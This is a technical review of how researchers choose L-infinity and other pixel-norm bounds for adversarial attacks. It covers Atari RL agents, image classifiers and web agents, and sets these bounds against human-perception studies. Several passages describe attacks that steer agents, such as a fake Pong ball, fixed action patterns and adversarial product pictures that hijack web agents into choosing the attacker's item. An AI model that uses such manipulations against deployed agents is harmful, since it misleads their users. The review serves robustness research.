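Huang and colleagues measured ε after all these steps, on the stacked frames with values from 0 to 1. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which train a policy to output action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points and attacked up to three of those that scored within 80% of the maximum. They used versions of the fast gradient sign method for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

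All the policies were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN tended to be the most vulnerable. In many cases, perturbations within an L-infinity bound of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Huang and colleagues point out that these attacked frames are indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8 bits.

The arithmetic is simple. A pixel at grey level 87 becomes 87/255, or about 0.3412, at the network's input. An attack that adds 0.001 raises it by 0.255 of a grey level, to 87.255. If a program now stores the frame in 8 bits, it rounds this value back to 87, and the perturbation is gone. Any change of less than half a grey level, or about 0.002, vanishes in the same way, provided that the original value was a whole number. (Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding behaves differently, because it would turn 86.745 into 86.)

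Rounding to 8 bits erases such an attack, so it is invisible on an ordinary 8-bit display but also absent from any 8-bit camera feed or screenshot. The attacker has to change the pixel values after the system last stores them in 8 bits, which usually means working inside the agent's own software. Tekgul and colleagues remark that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations at all. Such an attack is better evidence of how sensitive these policies are than of a danger to a robot with a camera.

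Agents are also vulnerable to changes large enough to store in an 8-bit image. One attack by Tekgul and colleagues reduced returns by more than half at ε = 0.004, which is just over one grey level. Rounding to whole grey levels can also break larger bounds. A bound of 0.01 equals 2.55 grey levels, so it allows a change of at most 2 whole levels, but rounding to the nearest level gives 3.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) measured how rounding pixel values affects attacks on image classifiers. Rounding barely affected large perturbations but could make small ones fail, especially when the attack had stopped just past the point where the classifier's answer changes. This suggests storing images even more coarsely as a defence, and *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes reducing the input's colour depth as effective. With 5 bits per value, the stored values are about eight grey levels apart.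 If a program rounds to multiples of 8, a change from 81 to 83 disappears because both round to 80, but a change from 83 to 85 becomes a change from 80 to 88. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can look for pixels whose values are close to a rounding threshold. Tekgul and colleagues note that feature squeezing, a detection method that uses this kind of reduction, is not robust against attackers who adapt to it.

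The L1 attack by Huang and colleagues avoids these rounding problems because it changes a few pixels by large amounts. Against a Pong agent, the best perturbation it found painted a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Even at ε = 0.001, the matched L1 budget is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. The same ε can therefore describe both an attack that disappears when the frame is saved and one that anyone could see.

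Huang and colleagues also attacked policies whose networks they treated as unknown, by computing the perturbation on another policy for the same game. This worked less well, particularly when a different algorithm had trained the other policy, but it still lowered the return significantly in most games. The L1 attacks lost the least effectiveness. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the agent's network, but still needs access to the network's input to make changes as small as 0.001.

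### One frame in four inputs

The agent usually adds the newest frame to its stack of four at each decision and drops the oldest, so each frame appears in four successive inputs. An attacker at the network's input can alter the frame differently each time. With a bound of two grey levels, a pixel at level 100 might appear as 102, 98, 101 and then 99, although all four values should come from the same moment in the game. An attacker at the camera can change the pixel only once, say to 102, and the agent then sees 102 in all four inputs. This attacker must also choose the change before the next three frames exist.

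If ε at the network's input is the same in both cases, an attacker who changes the stack directly can do everything an attacker at the camera can, and more. A proof that an agent withstands every bounded change to the stack therefore also covers attacks at the camera. But a successful attack on the stack does not show that an attack at the camera would succeed.

Many early attacks altered the whole stack of frames, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the agent's internal state as the usual target of traditional methods. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin object in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that this means rewriting the agent's memory. They add that it can also break the bound, depending on how the attacker's program works. If the program saves its changes and alters the stored frames again at each decision,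 a pixel could go from 100 to 108 over four decisions, even though the bound permits a change of only 2.

They therefore attacked only the newest frame. On Space Invaders, perturbations with bounds of no more than 0.1 grey levels cut the return by over half for both DQN and a later agent, Rainbow. This attack doesn't require changing old frames, but 8-bit storage would still round away an L-infinity change of this size.

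In a follow-up, *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) computed one fixed pattern for each action in advance. At every step the attacker adds the pattern for the desired action to the newest frame. With large enough bounds, this made the agent take the desired action more than 99% of the time, whereas the fast gradient sign method, also limited to the newest frame, reached about 75% at best on Space Invaders. The paper's numbers show that it measures ε after resizing, although it calls its targets raw observations. It gives the fast gradient sign attack an L2 norm of 2.52 at ε = 0.03, which is 0.03 × 84, the value for an 84 × 84 pixel frame.

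Tekgul and colleagues compared three ways of perturbing the stack. The fast gradient sign method computes a new perturbation for each stack and has to rewrite the frames already in memory. Their method UAP-S prepares four fixed patterns in advance, one for each position in the stack, and UAP-O uses a single pattern for all four. UAP-O suits an attacker at the camera whether or not each frame keeps its position, but UAP-S does so only if it does. Frames keep their positions if the agent starts a new stack every four frames, as their description implies, but not if successive stacks overlap.

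At ε = 0.01, the single pattern used by UAP-O did nearly as much harm as the other two attacks, so in these simple games an attacker who can alter each frame only once is almost as effective. A DQN agent that normally won Pong by 21 points lost by 21 under both the fast gradient sign method and UAP-S, and by 19.8 under UAP-O. In Freeway, its return fell from 34 to 0 under the fast gradient sign method, 2.1 under UAP-S and 4.0 under UAP-O. UAP-O needed a somewhat larger bound to become effective, about 0.006 compared with 0.004 for UAP-S.

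## How the size of the bound is chosen

Published bounds range from a quarter of a grey level to more than 70 grey levels. Researchers give five kinds of reason for using an L-infinity bound or for choosing its size. One is a claim about perception, that people can't see changes below a certain threshold. The other four are the precision of stored images, comparison with earlier papers, mathematical convenience, and the errors of real sensors.

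### The precision of stored images

The precision argument goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who observe that 8-bit images discard all information below 1/255 of the range from black to white. They argue that it is not rational for a classifier to answer differently when every pixel changes by less than that. They therefore want the bound ε to be "small enough to be discarded by the sensor or data storage apparatus". They limit the argument to problems with well-separated classes.

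This argument is about the information an image stores, so it would hold even if no person ever looked at the image. It supports only bounds below ε = 1/255, because a change of one full grey level survives storage.

The picture that made the paper famous uses ε = .007, which seems to be a change of one grey level. According to the caption, .007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network, GoogLeNet, converts it to real numbers. That fits a scale from −1 to 1, on which one grey level is 2/255, or about .0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about .004, so someone who copied .007 into a program that uses that scale would allow a change of about 1.8 levels.

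Applying the argument to an agent requires knowing where the coarsest rounding happens. When software shrinks an Atari frame by averaging, the new pixels have fractional values. If the program keeps the fractions, a value of 100.2 instead of 100 may mean that one of the five or so original pixels was one level brighter, which is real information about the screen. If the program rounds the small frame to 8 bits, the fractions are lost and the argument applies again.

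Goodfellow and colleagues also used much larger bounds, which needed a different justification. They defend a bound of 0.25 on handwritten digits by pointing out that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink". A blank pixel can rise only to 0.25 and an inked one can fall only to 0.75, so the two remain distinct and people can still read the digits. They are claiming that the change preserves meaning, even though it is visible. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.1, but preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this bound doesn't convert simply into grey levels.

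### How eight grey levels became standard

The bound of 8/255 for small photographs comes largely from Mądry and colleagues, who used it on the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. They say the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity and, citing Goodfellow and colleagues, call the L-infinity ball a "natural notion". They give no reason in the main text for choosing eight levels rather than four or twelve.

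"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" came with public code and an invitation to other researchers to attack its networks. Later attacks and defences were easiest to compare with its results at the same bound. Eight pixel levels also made a useful test because networks could resist attacks of that size, but only partly. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A much larger bound might have left nothing to measure, since in the paper's experiments small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned only to give the same answer for every image.

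For larger photographs, such as those in ImageNet, the usual bound became 4/255, half the 8/255 used for 32 × 32 images. The origin of this number is less clear, but part of the reason may be that it is easier to train a network to resist a smaller bound. Halving the bound does not make the two tests equal in any obvious sense. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one. If every value changes by the full bound, the L2 norm is about 1.7 for the small image and 6.1 for the large one. The two norms would match if the bound on the large image were about 1.14/255.

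In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used a bound of ε = 1/255 for Atari agents. They give no reason for the value in their description of the Atari experiments, but it is the smallest change that an 8-bit frame can store. A ten-step PGD attack within this bound took their standard DQN agent from winning Pong by 21 points to losing by 21, and reduced its BankHeist score from 1,308 to 56.

Their defended agents did much better, and one still won Pong by 21 points. Once a defence keeps a perfect score at one grey level, researchers can no longer use that bound to tell whether the next defence is better. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore claimed resistance to perturbations up to five times stronger, and they reported high rewards at 5/255 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Other work on Atari agents uses 3/255 and 15/255. All these values are whole numbers of grey levels, which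 is consistent with researchers starting at one level and raising the bound as defences improved, though this history is inferred from the numbers and not documented.

Some papers in this literature explicitly give comparison with earlier work as a reason for their choice of bound, as did half of the papers using pixel norms that Sen and colleagues surveyed. Oikarinen and colleagues also give this reason, although they note that their method could be extended to rotations and changes of colour or brightness.

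This is a sound reason for testing every method in a study at the same bound, but it doesn't show that the bound is the right size. It can also lead researchers to use a number well outside the conditions that originally justified it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, limit their changes to 16/255 by default. They cite "standard practice" for using an L-infinity bound and refer to Mądry and colleagues, who had referred to Goodfellow and colleagues, whose argument covers changes of less than one grey level.

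The practice of sharing a bound has exceptions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) compares several attacks on Atari agents at the same noise level for a given game and agent, but that level varies from 0.001 for one Pong agent to 0.014 for several others. These are L2 bounds, which appear to be scaled by the square root of the input size, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. If so, they correspond to a typical change per pixel of 0.3 to 3.6 grey levels. One can therefore rank the attacks within a game, but the scores alone are not enough to conclude that one game's agent is more robust than another's.

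### An assumed threshold of visibility

Many authors also suggest that people will not see a change within the bound. Han and colleagues say that their bound helps keep the altered picture visually similar to the original. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) study assistants that store a user's pictures and consult them in later conversations. They call their perturbations imperceptible and limit them with an L-infinity bound.

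Imperceptibility would be a good reason for choosing a particular bound if the bound came from a measured threshold of visibility. The measurement would have to use images similar to the ones being attacked, shown at the size and for the length of time that an inspector would see them.

Han and colleagues print a Walmart page with a product picture altered by 8 and by 16 grey levels, and cropped views at 8, 16 and 32. Readers can form an impression from these, but a red box on the page shows them where to look, and Han and colleagues report no test with human viewers. The general aim of visual similarity also doesn't explain why the bound should be 16 rather than 8 or 32. A larger bound helps the attacker, since average success in their tests on shopping sites rose from 73.2% at 8 levels to 98.9% at 32. The upper limit therefore has to depend on something other than the attacker's interest,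 and if visibility is the criterion, it has to be measured.

The pixel range itself sets another kind of limit. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey. They used this to question a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attacker. However, this limit is 128 grey levels, and a viewer would notice much smaller changes.

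### Bounds that are easy to compute with

An L-infinity bound limits each pixel independently, so the projection in PGD is simple clipping. Mądry and colleagues add that stepping by the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose.

The same independence makes it possible to prove that an agent's choice cannot change. Oikarinen and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. Each input value x starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε. When a layer forms a weighted sum, the middle of the new range is the weighted sum of the old middles, and its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, and the method does the same to both limits. The result is a range for each action's score. If the lower limit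 for the chosen action is above the upper limits for all the others, no perturbation within ε can change the choice.

The four-pixel agent from the beginning goes left if 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ is positive. On its screen the sum is 0.2, and changing each pixel by at most ε can move the sum by up to 8ε in either direction. With ε = 6/255, the sum stays between about 0.01 and 0.39, so the agent certainly goes left. With ε = 8/255, the sum can range from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to go left.

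The range is exact for this one-layer agent, but it can be much too wide in deeper networks. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the program treats the two units as independent and reports a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of an agent's actions that they can certify with related methods. Their Pong agent, which they defended by training with PGD, kept its score of 21 under attack with a bound of one grey level, but they could certify none of its actions. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether a better attack would have succeeded or the calculated ranges were too wide.

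Training can also use the ranges. Oikarinen and colleagues penalise a DQN agent when the range for a worse action overlaps the range for the action it took, weighting the penalty by how much worse the other action is. They chose interval bounds for efficiency and report that their agents took 2 to 10 times less compute to train than those of Zhang and colleagues.

Researchers like the L-infinity norm because it is convenient, which has nothing to do with perception. That convenience hardly helps them choose ε. If anything, it favours small values, because the ranges used in the proofs widen as ε grows and the proofs fail more often.

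### Sensor noise

Zhang and colleagues give a reason for the bound that applies even without an attacker. The set of allowed observations might cover, for example, "bounded sensor measurement errors." They illustrate this with a car that plans its route from an inaccurate position reading and drives into a wall.

Treating ε as a bound on sensor error gives it a physical meaning if someone knows the sensor's greatest error. The right value then depends on the sensor and the units. Zhang and colleagues used bounds from 0.05 to 1.5 for different simulated robots, which receive body measurements instead of images. An Atari emulator has no sensor and supplies every frame exactly, so this reasoning can't be used to choose ε for Atari.

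Random noise also fits an L-infinity bound badly, because the largest of many errors tends to grow with their number. If a camera's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two grey levels, a single value is off by more than eight levels only about 6 times in 100,000. That gives an average of about two such errors among the 28,224 values of an Atari-sized input, and about 175 among the 2,764,800 values of a 1280 × 720 colour screenshot. Nearly every image of the larger size would break an 8/255 bound without any attack.

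Even when noise stays within the bound, it rarely resembles the worst case. One robot tested by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated two-legged walker, earned an average return of 4,620 without noise, 4,480 with random noise and 914 under the strongest attack at the same bound. A robot that fails the worst-case test may therefore cope well with noise from its own sensors. The test makes more sense for errors that affect many pixels together, such as a wrong exposure, or for a device whose maker guarantees a maximum error and whose failure would have serious consequences.

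### The bounds side by side

The table lists bounds from the studies above, converted to grey levels. All are L-infinity bounds except that of Qiaoben and colleagues.

| Study | Domain | Image size | ε in grey levels | Reason the authors state | Visibility tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Photographs (ImageNet) | 224 × 224 | 1 (given as .007) | Smallest bit of an 8-bit image | No |
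| Goodfellow and colleagues | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 | 64 | Pixels are ink or no ink; digits stay readable | No |
| Mądry and colleagues | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 | 77 | None for the value | No |
| Mądry and colleagues | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 | 8 | None for the value | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Atari games | 84 × 84 | 1 | None for the value | No |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | ProcGen games | 64 × 64 | 5 | Norm follows earlier work | No |
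| Qiaoben and colleagues | Atari games | 84 × 84 | 0.3 to 3.6 (L2, typical change per pixel) | Setup follows earlier work | No |
| Han and colleagues | Pictures on web pages | Varies | 16; also 8 and 32 | Standard practice; visual similarity | No, examples only |

The two bounds with a reason for their size both come from Goodfellow and colleagues, and neither reason is a visibility threshold.

### Why a bound for photographs doesn't carry over

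An ε of 8/255 allows a larger total change to a stack of four 84 × 84 Atari frames than to a CIFAR-10 image, because the stack has about nine times as many values. Keeping the maximum L2 norm of the change the same would require lowering the bound from 8 grey levels to 2.6, and keeping the L1 norm the same would require lowering it to 0.9. For a 1280 × 720 screenshot, the corresponding bounds are 0.27 and 0.009 grey levels. No single conversion is correct, because researchers must choose which norm to preserve.

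Game screens and web pages also differ from photographs in content. They have large areas of a single colour, with no texture to hide a pattern. They also show important details in very few pixels, such as the ball in Pong or a digit in a price, whereas the label of a photograph usually depends on a large object.

How people view the images also matters. The agent receives an 84 × 84 grayscale frame, but a person playing the game would normally see the colour screen, enlarged and moving. A threshold measured on still photographs is therefore a poor guide to what that person would notice.

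An attacker may control only one picture on a web page, so a value of ε for a web agent means little without the size of the area it applies to. Han and colleagues apply their bound to that picture alone and leave the rest of the page unchanged. In one experiment they kept the bound fixed and varied the share of the screenshot the picture filled. The agent chose the attacker's item 62.8% of the time when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. On a 1280 × 720 screen, these shares correspond to squares about 136, 215 and 304 pixels wide.

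### Reporting a curve

Since no single value of ε suits every agent, it is better to report the return at many values, starting at zero. Suppose one agent scores 20 in Pong when ε is one grey level and −15 when it is three, while another scores 16 and 12. Which agent ranks higher then depends on the level reported. Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for their classifiers. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, the value they had used in training. A single result at 0.3 would not have shown this drop. Qiaoben and colleagues plotted similar curves of return for simulated robots, using 50 episodes for each result.

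A curve can also reveal a weak attack. Every change allowed at two grey levels is also allowed at three, so the worst-case return cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the attack has missed a more damaging change. At 128 levels the attacker can turn the whole screen a uniform grey, so the attack is too weak if the agent still scores better than it would with a blank screen.

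The plot should include a second curve for random noise within the same bound. In Qiaoben and colleagues' study, random noise cut the return of a DQN agent playing Space Invaders from 509 to 217, so much of the damage there did not require a carefully chosen perturbation. In Pong, random noise lowered the return only from 20.5 to 19.9, while the strongest attacks lowered it to −21. Han and colleagues tested random noise as a possible defence for web agents, adding it to all the product pictures on a page. Even without an attack, the noise reduced the agents' accuracy from 100% to 90.2% at 8/255 and to 58.5% at 16/255.

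Visibility has to be measured separately, on the images that the agent's inspector would see. Sen and colleagues offer a workable procedure, in which each participant started with an original photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could go back to the original at any time. In four extra trials, heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20, and the researchers excluded the 26 of 68 participants who missed it.

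One could do the same for a game player with recorded screens at their normal size and speed, and for a web agent with whole pages on an ordinary monitor. The perturbations should come from the attack under study. An attack at the network's input may not change the inspector's screen, and then there is nothing to measure. Otherwise, researchers can mark the range of detection thresholds on the plot of return against ε, so that readers can see how much return the agent has lost at the ε where people start to notice.

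## What people notice and pixel norms miss

People may overlook a change of 30 grey levels in a small patch of a photograph and notice a change of four levels spread across a whole picture. The L-infinity norm ranks them the wrong way round because it measures only the largest change to any one pixel value. Several experiments have measured what people notice in attacked images, and researchers have proposed other distance measures that may match human vision better.

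### What makes a change visible

People see differences in brightness mostly as proportions. Under good conditions, they can tell two large, adjoining patches apart when one emits about 1% more light. A standard monitor converts grey levels to light along a curve, so the same 8-level change alters the light by different proportions depending on the starting level. Raising a pixel from 128 to 136 makes it emit 14% more light, while lowering a white pixel from 255 to 247 makes it emit 7% less. Raising a nearly black pixel from 10 to 18 doubles its light, but in a lit room, light reflected from the screen hides much of the difference.

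Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is and how far away the viewer is. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat about two to five times per degree of visual angle (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length), and they can't see patterns that repeat more than about 60 times per degree. On a 24-inch full HD monitor 60 cm away, one degree covers about 38 pixels, so a pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels repeats 19 times per degree. People need much more contrast to see it than to see stripes four pixels wide, which repeat about five times per degree. From twice the distance, the alternating pixels repeat 38 times per degree and are harder still to see.

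Texture hides faint patterns of similar fineness, an effect that vision scientists call masking. Noise that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in fur or gravel.

Colour also affects visibility. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) add random noise of up to 15 grey levels in either direction to a plain green patch. The same noise is visible in the green channel but invisible in the blue channel. Luminance may explain the difference, since a change of 15 levels shifts it by about 8.8 levels in green but only 1.7 in blue, although the L-infinity norm is 15 in both cases.

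People notice changes to eyes, faces and text sooner than changes elsewhere, and they easily see a straight edge where a changed region meets an unchanged one. In video, a pattern that differs from frame to frame may flicker.

### Photographs, game screens and web pages

These facts suggest that people notice perturbations within a given bound more easily on a game screen or a web page than on most photographs. This is an inference from how vision works in general, and confirming it would require testing people with such screens.

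In a photograph of an animal, the fur masks noise much better than a blurred background does. Pong's plain background has no texture to hide noise. Its grayscale level is about 87, and raising a pixel from 87 to 95 makes it emit 20% more light. The background of Space Invaders is black, so an attacker can only brighten it. If the attack raises half the pixels from 0 to 8, those pixels emit about 0.2% as much light as white ones. A viewer might see faint speckles in a dark room and nothing in a bright one.

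Enlarging the frame makes the pattern coarser. If a monitor shows an 84 × 84 frame at 12 times its size, a pattern of alternating pixels repeats about 1.6 times per degree of visual angle instead of 19. The lower rate is close to the range where people see best. An inspector who enlarges the logged frames would therefore be much more likely to notice the perturbation than one who views them at original size.

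On a white web page, an attacker can only darken the background. If an attack would raise half the pixel values by eight levels and lower the rest by eight, the first half stay at 255 and the others drop to 247. The page then has a faint grey speckle and emits about 3.5% less light on average. If the perturbation covers only one rectangle, its edge may be easier to see than the speckle. A perturbation inside a textured product photograph would be harder to notice, but many product photographs also have white backgrounds.

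### Strengthening a change until people notice it

Sen and colleagues used their step-by-step procedure to test whether any pixel norm matches what people notice. They recruited 42 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels.

Each photograph appeared with ten patterns of change. Two came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, aimed at the image classifier Inception V3. In the other eight, each step moved every chosen pixel value one grey level towards the middle of the range. These eight patterns changed one value, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203. Some changed only red values and others all three colours. The changed pixels formed a rectangle, lay scattered as dots, or surrounded the animal's eyes.

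The design makes it possible to test all pixel norms at once. If s values each change by a levels, the p-norm of the change is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

If people noticed a change whenever some p-norm reached a fixed threshold, two patterns that alter the same number of values (s) in the same photograph would become noticeable at the same change per value (a), whatever p is. On the cat photograph, two patterns each changed 288 red values, but the median threshold was 62 grey levels for scattered dots and 37 for changes around the eyes. On the panda, two patterns also altered 288 values each. The median threshold was 57.5 for changes to the red values of 288 scattered pixels and 31 for changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels. Statistical tests showed that differences this large were very unlikely to be due to chance, so no choice of p can fit the results.

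For the panda photograph, the median threshold was 6 levels for a large central rectangle and 9.5 for the whole picture, even though changing the whole picture includes changing the rectangle. Changing more pixels made the perturbation harder to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's edge stood out against the black and white animal. A pixel norm can't reproduce this effect, because changing additional values never makes a norm smaller.

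The thresholds for two rectangles on the cat photograph show how much the choice of norm matters. The norms in the table are calculated from the median thresholds.

| | Small rectangle | Large rectangle | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8 × 12 | 101 × 101 | |
| Values changed | 288 | 30,603 | 106 |
| L-infinity norm at threshold | 35 | 12 | 0.34 |
| L1 norm at threshold | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
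| L2 norm at threshold | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm at threshold | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |

If a norm matched perception, its ratio in the last column would be 1. Large areas are easier to see, but the L-infinity norm doesn't account for this, and the L1 and L2 norms give it too much weight. The 3-norm lies between them and comes closest. A norm with p of about 4.4 would fit these two rectangles exactly, but it would still not fit the dots and the eyes. Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm varied least across all the patterns at the point where people noticed a change, though it still varied considerably.

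*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, compares the thresholds at which people noticed changes with the customary bound of eight grey levels. For the gradient-sign attack on the panda, people noticed the change at a median of 4 levels, so the bound permits attacks that many people would see. The panda picture by Goodfellow and colleagues, with a change of about one level, is well below this threshold. For the small rectangle on the cat, the bound is too strict. Inception V3 misclassified the cat as a lynx once the change reached 20 levels, while people noticed nothing until 35. An attacker could use any level between those two, and a defender who considered only changes of up to 8 would miss the attack. Changing ε can't correct both errors, because the first requires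 a lower bound and the second a higher one.

Sen and colleagues compare measures by taking the distance at which people noticed a change for each of the ten patterns, then dividing the largest distance by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1. The table gives their estimates, based on the median of the participants who noticed each change. "Deep network" means the L2 distance between the values in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 for the two images. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares small windows of two images.

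| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Deep network | 512 | 683 | 381 |

These ratios depend entirely on the most extreme pair of patterns. For the L2 norm and the 3-norm, judging from the numbers, that pair is a change to one red value and a change to the whole picture. In about half the trials with a single red value, the participant gave up without seeing anything, even at 128 levels, and the medians leave those trials out. When Sen and colleagues instead used the first quartile and included those trials, the 3-norm remained the best measure for the macaw and the cat, with scores of 5.7 and 7.6, and the L-infinity norm remained the best for the panda. Few attackers would compare a single altered value with an altered picture, so the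 large ratios exaggerate how badly a measure would do on ordinary attacks.

The thresholds also depend on the procedure. Participants used their own desktops, laptops or tablets, so screens and viewing distances varied. They knew a change was coming and could go back to the original, which an inspector often can't do. But a change that grows slowly may be harder to notice than one that appears all at once. The values of 4 and 35 levels are therefore useful mainly in comparison with each other, not as thresholds for every viewer or photograph.

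### Small norms and similar images

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, show that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, since images can look alike when the distance between them is large and look different when it is small.

To show that images can look alike without a small norm between them, they use two 32 × 32-pixel photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both animals look much as they did before. Yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture, and the largest change was at least 0.87 of the full range, or about 222 grey levels. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.

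To show that a small norm isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments, each on a different norm, with 399 people in total. Each participant sorted 25 images into ten categories. In each experiment, one group saw the originals, another saw attacks meant to be inconspicuous, and a third saw changes of similar size meant to mislead people as well as the classifier. Each participant saw only one kind of image, so nobody could compare an original with its altered version. The table gives the share of correct labels.

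| Norm and images | Size of the change | Originals | Attacks meant to look similar | Changes meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | About 4.9% of pixels in attacks, 4.5% in misleading changes | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in photo-editing software, changing as few pixels as possible to make both people and the network misread them. Participants' average confidence in their wrong answers was 4.19 out of 5. For the photographs, a program searched for attacks within the L-infinity bound while either raising or lowering their structural similarity to the original. Both groups of images had the same bound, but people labelled 79% correctly in one group and 36% in the other.

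The L-infinity result applies to a change of 25.5 grey levels, more than three times the usual bound for images of this size. It does not show that a change of eight levels can make people mistake a dog for a horse. Sharif and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the value of 0.1, but the earlier paper used a different pixel scale, so the two bounds may differ.

The L2 bound permits images that reduce accuracy below the 57% in the L2 experiment. If each of a photograph's 3,072 values changes by 0.1, the L2 norm of the change is about 5.5, which is under the bound of 6. The bound therefore permits every change of the kind that reduced accuracy to 36%.

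When people give two images different labels, the images don't look the same to them, but people can also see noise on a picture of a dog and still call it a dog. The experiments were therefore a strict test of dissimilarity, and many more of the attacked images may have looked wrong without changing anyone's answer. Sharif and colleagues also caution that their results concern what the bounds permit, so a particular attack within the same bounds may still be imperceptible.

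### How often people notice eight grey levels

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured how visible attacks are at the bounds researchers actually use. They showed people on Mechanical Turk an original photograph and an attacked version in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. Participants said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each.

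For L-infinity attacks, people answered "different" for 7% of pairs at a bound of two grey levels, 11% at four and 39% at eight. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs. If people who see no difference always answer "different" at this same rate, they saw a difference in (p − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041) of the pairs, where p is the share of "different" answers. This gives about 3%, 7% and 36% for the three bounds.

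The usual argument for small-norm attacks assumes that people won't notice a change within the bound. When people see a photograph for a second, this is nearly true at two grey levels and false at eight. Many viewers noticed changes of eight levels even though they had no time to search the picture and could not enlarge it.

The panda's threshold of four levels seems lower than these results would suggest, but the participants in that experiment had unlimited time, and the figure comes from a single photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues also used different attacks, aimed at adversarially trained classifiers, and the perturbations that fool these classifiers may look different from those that fool ordinary ones. The rates are therefore a better guide for photographs in general than for any one attack, and are of little use for plain backgrounds.

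### Comparing measures on the same images

Other measures may fit perception better than pixel norms do. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues compared 18 measures. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 attacked images. In a laboratory with fixed lighting, 18 people with no training in judging images viewed each attacked image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

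The table shows how closely some of the measures followed the average ratings. The linear correlation is calculated after fitting a curve to the scores, while the rank correlation depends only on how a measure ranks the images. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
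| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that researchers should replace them with measures of image fidelity. Their results support this for the L-infinity norm, which came last by a wide margin, but the case against the L2 norm is weaker. Its rank correlation of 0.958 is higher than SSIM's and second only to MAD's. PSNR has the same rank correlation because it is a logarithm of the mean squared change, so it ranks images of equal size the same way the L2 norm does. The linear correlations of the two differ because of the shape of the fitted curve.

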